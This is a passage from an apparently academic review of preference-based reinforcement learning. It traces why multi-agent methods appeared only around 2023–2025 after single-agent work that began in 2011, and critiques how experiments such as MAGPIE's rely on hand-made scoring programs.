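Mu and colleagues motivate MAGPIE with tasks where writing a precise reward is impractical, but in their experiments, programs did all the judging using what they call "handmade metrics". The production line shows how much design this involves. Its true reward at each step is

$$r = 0.5 \times \text{finished tasks} - 1.0 \times \text{overflow} - 0.02 \times \text{energy}$$

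where overflow counts the tasks that don't fit into a stage's queue. The program that judges the first stage considers its efficiency and the output of the whole line, with penalties if its own queue or the next stage's overflows. The program for the last stage considers finished tasks and its own queue only. Somebody therefore decided by hand which stage should take the blame for which overflow, and that is the credit-assignment problem the method is supposed to solve.

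These programs also score every segment and label the higher-scoring one as preferred. A designer who has such scores could use them directly as rewards. Converting them into comparisons discards the size of each difference, which the reward model then has to estimate.

Having programs answer in place of people saves time in an experiment, since each round of feedback here involved 900 answers for a team of three. Mu and colleagues also recommend automated rules for practical use, to avoid the cost of human judges. This makes most sense when a designer can rank outcomes but not score them, as with the rule that put survival first in the cancer simulation, whereas MAGPIE's programs add up scores.

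Language models don't need a scoring formula, but someone still has to describe the behaviour to them. For the StarCraft battles, the descriptions given to GPT-4o included each unit's health, shields and position. Bui and colleagues couldn't extract comparable details from the simulated robots' states, so they used only rule-based labels for the robots.

As of 2025, there were reportedly no human-labelled preference datasets for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Both AMADPO and MAGPIE depend on a judge being able to assess one agent's contribution to a team, but neither method's experiments tested whether people can do this reliably.

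## Why single-agent tasks came first

PbRL began in 2011, but most of the multi-agent methods in the last two sections date from 2024 or later. The gap is surprising because one of the two founding papers started from swarm robotics.

### The record up to 2017

The two founding papers of preference-based reinforcement learning appeared at the same conference. Cheng and colleagues ranked the actions in a given state, while Akrour and colleagues, who wanted to program swarms, ranked whole policies. A year later, Meunier, Deguchi and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Direct Value Learning*. They used the term "inverse macro-micro problem" for the task of working out each robot's behaviour from the swarm's goal.

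The swarm group saw the need for multi-agent methods from the start, so lack of interest can't explain the delay. But their work soon narrowed to one robot. The 2012 paper on APRIL, also by Akrour and colleagues, uses swarms as its example of a task without a usable reward, but its experiments have one agent. Sebag and colleagues opened their 2013 talk with three swarm projects, but its subject was training one robot with limited resources.

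The field was still working out its basic definitions. In a preliminary 2013 survey, Fürnkranz and colleagues wrote that it was unclear exactly what preference learning was and how it related to other reinforcement learning tasks. In their full survey in 2017, Wirth and colleagues settled on a process with two actors, an agent and an expert who evaluates its behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues published their Atari system in the same year. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) calls it the first method to represent the learned score with a deep neural network. The paper still defines PbRL with one set of actions and one policy.

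### Two participants, one learner

Some early tasks did involve a second participant, but the researchers set them up so that only one had to learn.

Meunier and colleagues taught a robot with a camera to follow another robot. They placed the follower behind the leader and had both drive straight ahead. Small mechanical differences made the robots drift apart, and the follower lost sight of the leader after about 53 time steps on average. The researchers therefore assumed that each moment was worse than the one before, and fitted a scoring function V such that

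$$V(s_t) > V(s_{t'}) \quad\text{whenever } t < t'$$

This gave them comparisons without a judge. A recording of 128 steps contains 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 ordered pairs, so their 11 recordings provided about 89,000 pairs. In tests with a leader that turned to avoid obstacles, the follower kept up for more than 60 steps in about 40% of the trials.

The leader did not learn, and Meunier and colleagues remark that changing its policy "amounts to considering a different environment". An MDP treats other agents the same way, as part of the environment.

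Chess has two players with opposite interests, but it can also be a task for one learner. In *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* (2012), Wirth and Fürnkranz turned experts' written comments on chess games into preferences. For example, a position that a commentator marks as winning for White ranks above one marked as equal. Fürnkranz and colleagues explain that such marks are relative, since two commentators may rate the same position differently, so it makes sense to compare them in pairs.

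Wirth and Fürnkranz extended the work in *On Learning from Game Annotations* (2015; online 2014). They derived millions of preferences from annotated games and used a ranking support vector machine to set the weights in the evaluation function of Cuckoo, a chess program. They then ran tournaments between versions of the program with different weights. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, 2017) gives more detail.

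The learned weights played slightly worse than the original ones, which a programmer had tuned by hand. Commentators mostly annotate interesting positions, so their comments rarely cover basic facts such as the value of an extra rook. This gap in the data caused the same kind of trouble as in the feeding task, where the recordings almost never showed a spoon past the mouth.

One learner is enough in chess because whatever helps White hurts Black equally. A single evaluation function serves both players, since White seeks high values and Black seeks low ones. The players also take turns and see the whole board, so every position has a best move. The players' interests are just as opposed in rock-paper-scissors, but no single action is best.

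Wirth and colleagues also describe a 2015 study in which Kupcsik and colleagues taught a robot arm to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. They trained it using comparisons between handovers, sometimes with ratings from 1 to 10. The robot had to adapt to the person's speed, but the algorithm learned only the robot's side of the exchange.

### Who began multi-agent PbRL?

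*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2024, says that it initiates the study of the subject. At least three papers came earlier.

Bhambri, Verma and colleagues appear to have been the first to make a similar claim, in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*. They published the paper in December 2023, revised it the following September, and call it "the first investigation of multi-agent PbRL". It defines a Markov game in which a person and a robot receive identical rewards. The robot doesn't know the reward function, so it asks the person to compare recordings of the team's behaviour. The bottle handover had already used preferences in a task that a person took part in, but Bhambri and colleagues were apparently the first to define the problem as a game.

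Zhu and colleagues published MAPT, their method for cooperative teams, in March 2024, and Kang and colleagues presented DPM at a workshop that year. Zhang and colleagues' claim therefore holds only for the narrower problem of finding a Nash equilibrium from a fixed set of preferences when the agents' interests may differ. In January 2025, Bui and colleagues still wrote that only a few recent studies had developed preference-based algorithms for several agents.

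### When a team counts as one agent

Bhambri and colleagues also show when their game stops being a multi-agent problem. If the person follows a single plan and the robot knows it, the robot can treat the person as part of the environment. Let π_H be the person's policy and T the transition function that depends on both participants' actions. The robot then faces an ordinary MDP with the transition function

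$$T'(s' \mid s, a_R) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$$

Suppose the person fetches a bowl 80% of the time when the soup is ready. To the robot, this is simply an 80% chance that a bowl will appear.

People may also find it easier to follow a fixed plan than to adapt to a partner. In a study with 20 participants who played a soup-making game with an AI partner, everyone succeeded when they followed a fixed plan. When they had to adapt to the partner, they took significantly longer over each action and reported more frustration and mental effort.

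Training is much more demanding when the robot doesn't have the person's plan. The person may have to act alongside the robot for millions of steps as well as answer its queries. The robot can simulate the person's actions instead, but Bhambri and colleagues had it simulate random actions once it had used up its access to the person. It learned significantly worse when it lacked the person's policy or when the person switched between plans.

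A cooperative team can also be treated as a single agent if one controller receives all the observations and chooses every agent's action. The team then has one reward function and one policy, so any single-agent method applies in principle. The drawback is the number of joint actions, which is 5⁴ = 625 for four agents with five actions each.

This number matters a great deal for some methods. By Wirth's count, preference-based policy iteration needs

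$$k \times \frac{|A|(|A|-1)}{2} \times n$$

comparisons per round, where k is the number of sampled states, |A| the number of actions and n the number of rollouts for each action. With k and n both equal to 10, one agent with five actions needs 1,000 comparisons. A controller with 625 joint actions needs 19.5 million. Methods that compare recordings of complete behaviour avoid this growth in the number of questions, since the judge gives one answer for each pair of recordings however many robots appear in them.

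A central controller is also unrealistic for a swarm, where each robot acts on its own sensor readings. Akrour and colleagues solved this by giving both of their exploring robots the same policy. Their algorithm therefore had to search 121 network weights instead of the 242 that two separate policies would have needed. This probably helped considerably, since Wirth and colleagues write that such direct searches typically suit policies with fewer than about 100 parameters.

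Robots that share a policy can't easily take on different roles. Suppose two robots with identical sensor readings must each guard a different door. A policy without randomness sends both to the same door. If each robot instead independently chooses the left door with probability p, they cover both doors with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Separate policies could send them to different doors every time. Akrour and colleagues' policies involved no randomness, and the robots' sensors reached only 6 cm, so two robots in open space would have had the same readings and acted alike.

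Single-agent tasks avoided the problem of credit assignment between robots. They also had a single judge, so nobody had to decide what to do if a result was good for one robot and bad for another.

### Testing the explanations

The clearest explanation researchers gave at the time was the human effort that comparisons required. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues wrote that their method had to succeed with a few dozen to a couple of hundred demonstrations, because a person had to rank them. Wirth made efficiency the main theme of his dissertation. His method could learn to balance a pole with one comparison per policy update, while preference-based policy iteration needed at least 300 per round in the same set-up.

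More agents would have increased the effort required from people, but that can't have prevented multi-agent experiments altogether, because most of the early work used programs to answer the questions. Examples include the task with two exploring robots and Wirth's pole-balancing experiments. For years, though, the effort of getting human answers was a reason to improve the simplest case first.

The difficulty of the multi-agent problem doesn't fully explain why hardly anyone tried it. The problem is hard, as later work points out. Zhu and colleagues call the extension from single-agent tasks "nontrivial", and Bui and colleagues argue that single-agent methods are insufficient because the agents' policies depend on one another. But researchers were already trying to infer rewards for groups from demonstrations before PbRL began in 2011. Bhambri and colleagues cite work on inverse reinforcement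 learning for several agents from 2010.

The number of combined actions a team can take cannot explain the whole delay. One robot with four joints and five settings per joint has 625 possible commands, as many as four agents with five actions each. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with many joints in 2017, so training a small team under central control should have been feasible by then.

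The remaining explanations are inferences from the record. One is that a single judge gives the algorithm a single ordering to optimise. When comparisons pull the policy in different directions, the framework of Wirth and colleagues combines them into a weighted loss:

$$L(\pi,\zeta) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, L(\pi,\zeta_i)$$

Here ζᵢ is one comparison and αᵢ is its weight. With one judge, the weights determine how much each answer counts, but with several agents whose interests differ, they also determine how much each agent's interests count. Suppose plan X is worth 5 points to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, while plan Y is worth 2 and 3. With equal weights, X wins by 6 to 5. If agent 2 counts double, Y wins by 8 to 7. Wirth lists possible contradictions between human judges among the problems with human feedback, but in a game such disagreement is normal and the algorithm has to preserve it.

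The papers on shared goals came before the one on differing interests, which fits this explanation. But they came only nine months earlier, and a team with a shared goal has a single ordering, so the explanation can't account for the 12 years before the first of those papers.

Researchers may also have lacked the tools for multi-agent work. Deep learning methods for several agents, such as VDN and QMIX, date from around 2017 and 2018, so a preference-based method for a complex team would have had little to build on before then. That doesn't explain the next five years or so, when PbRL researchers were still trying to make single-agent learning efficient. Multi-agent researchers may have been waiting for efficient single-agent methods. Bhambri and colleagues built their two-agent methods by adapting three single-agent ones, PEBBLE (2021), SURF (2022) and RUNE (2022).

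Standard test tasks probably reinforced the focus on single agents. Wirth used pole balancing, mountain car and the acrobot. According to Abdelkareem and colleagues, the first PbRL benchmark, *B-Pref*, took its tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World. Each task has one agent, and researchers who use these tasks can compare a new method directly with older ones. Bhambri and colleagues, by contrast, had to adapt driving and robot tasks to force two agents to cooperate. But *B-Pref* used single-agent tasks in 2021 even though multi-agent ones such as Overcooked already existed, so the choice of tasks was also partly a result of the field's focus on one agent.

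A combination of these explanations fits the dates best. Until about 2018, comparisons took a lot of human effort to collect and multi-agent algorithms were immature. After that, one agent still needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons, so researchers had good reason to improve single-agent methods before adding more agents.

Starting with capable agents also has a practical benefit, because comparisons become more informative as a team improves. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), which trains teams of language models, points out that untrained models don't naturally cooperate, so many of the first recordings show little or no cooperation. The two exploring robots posed a similar problem in 2011.
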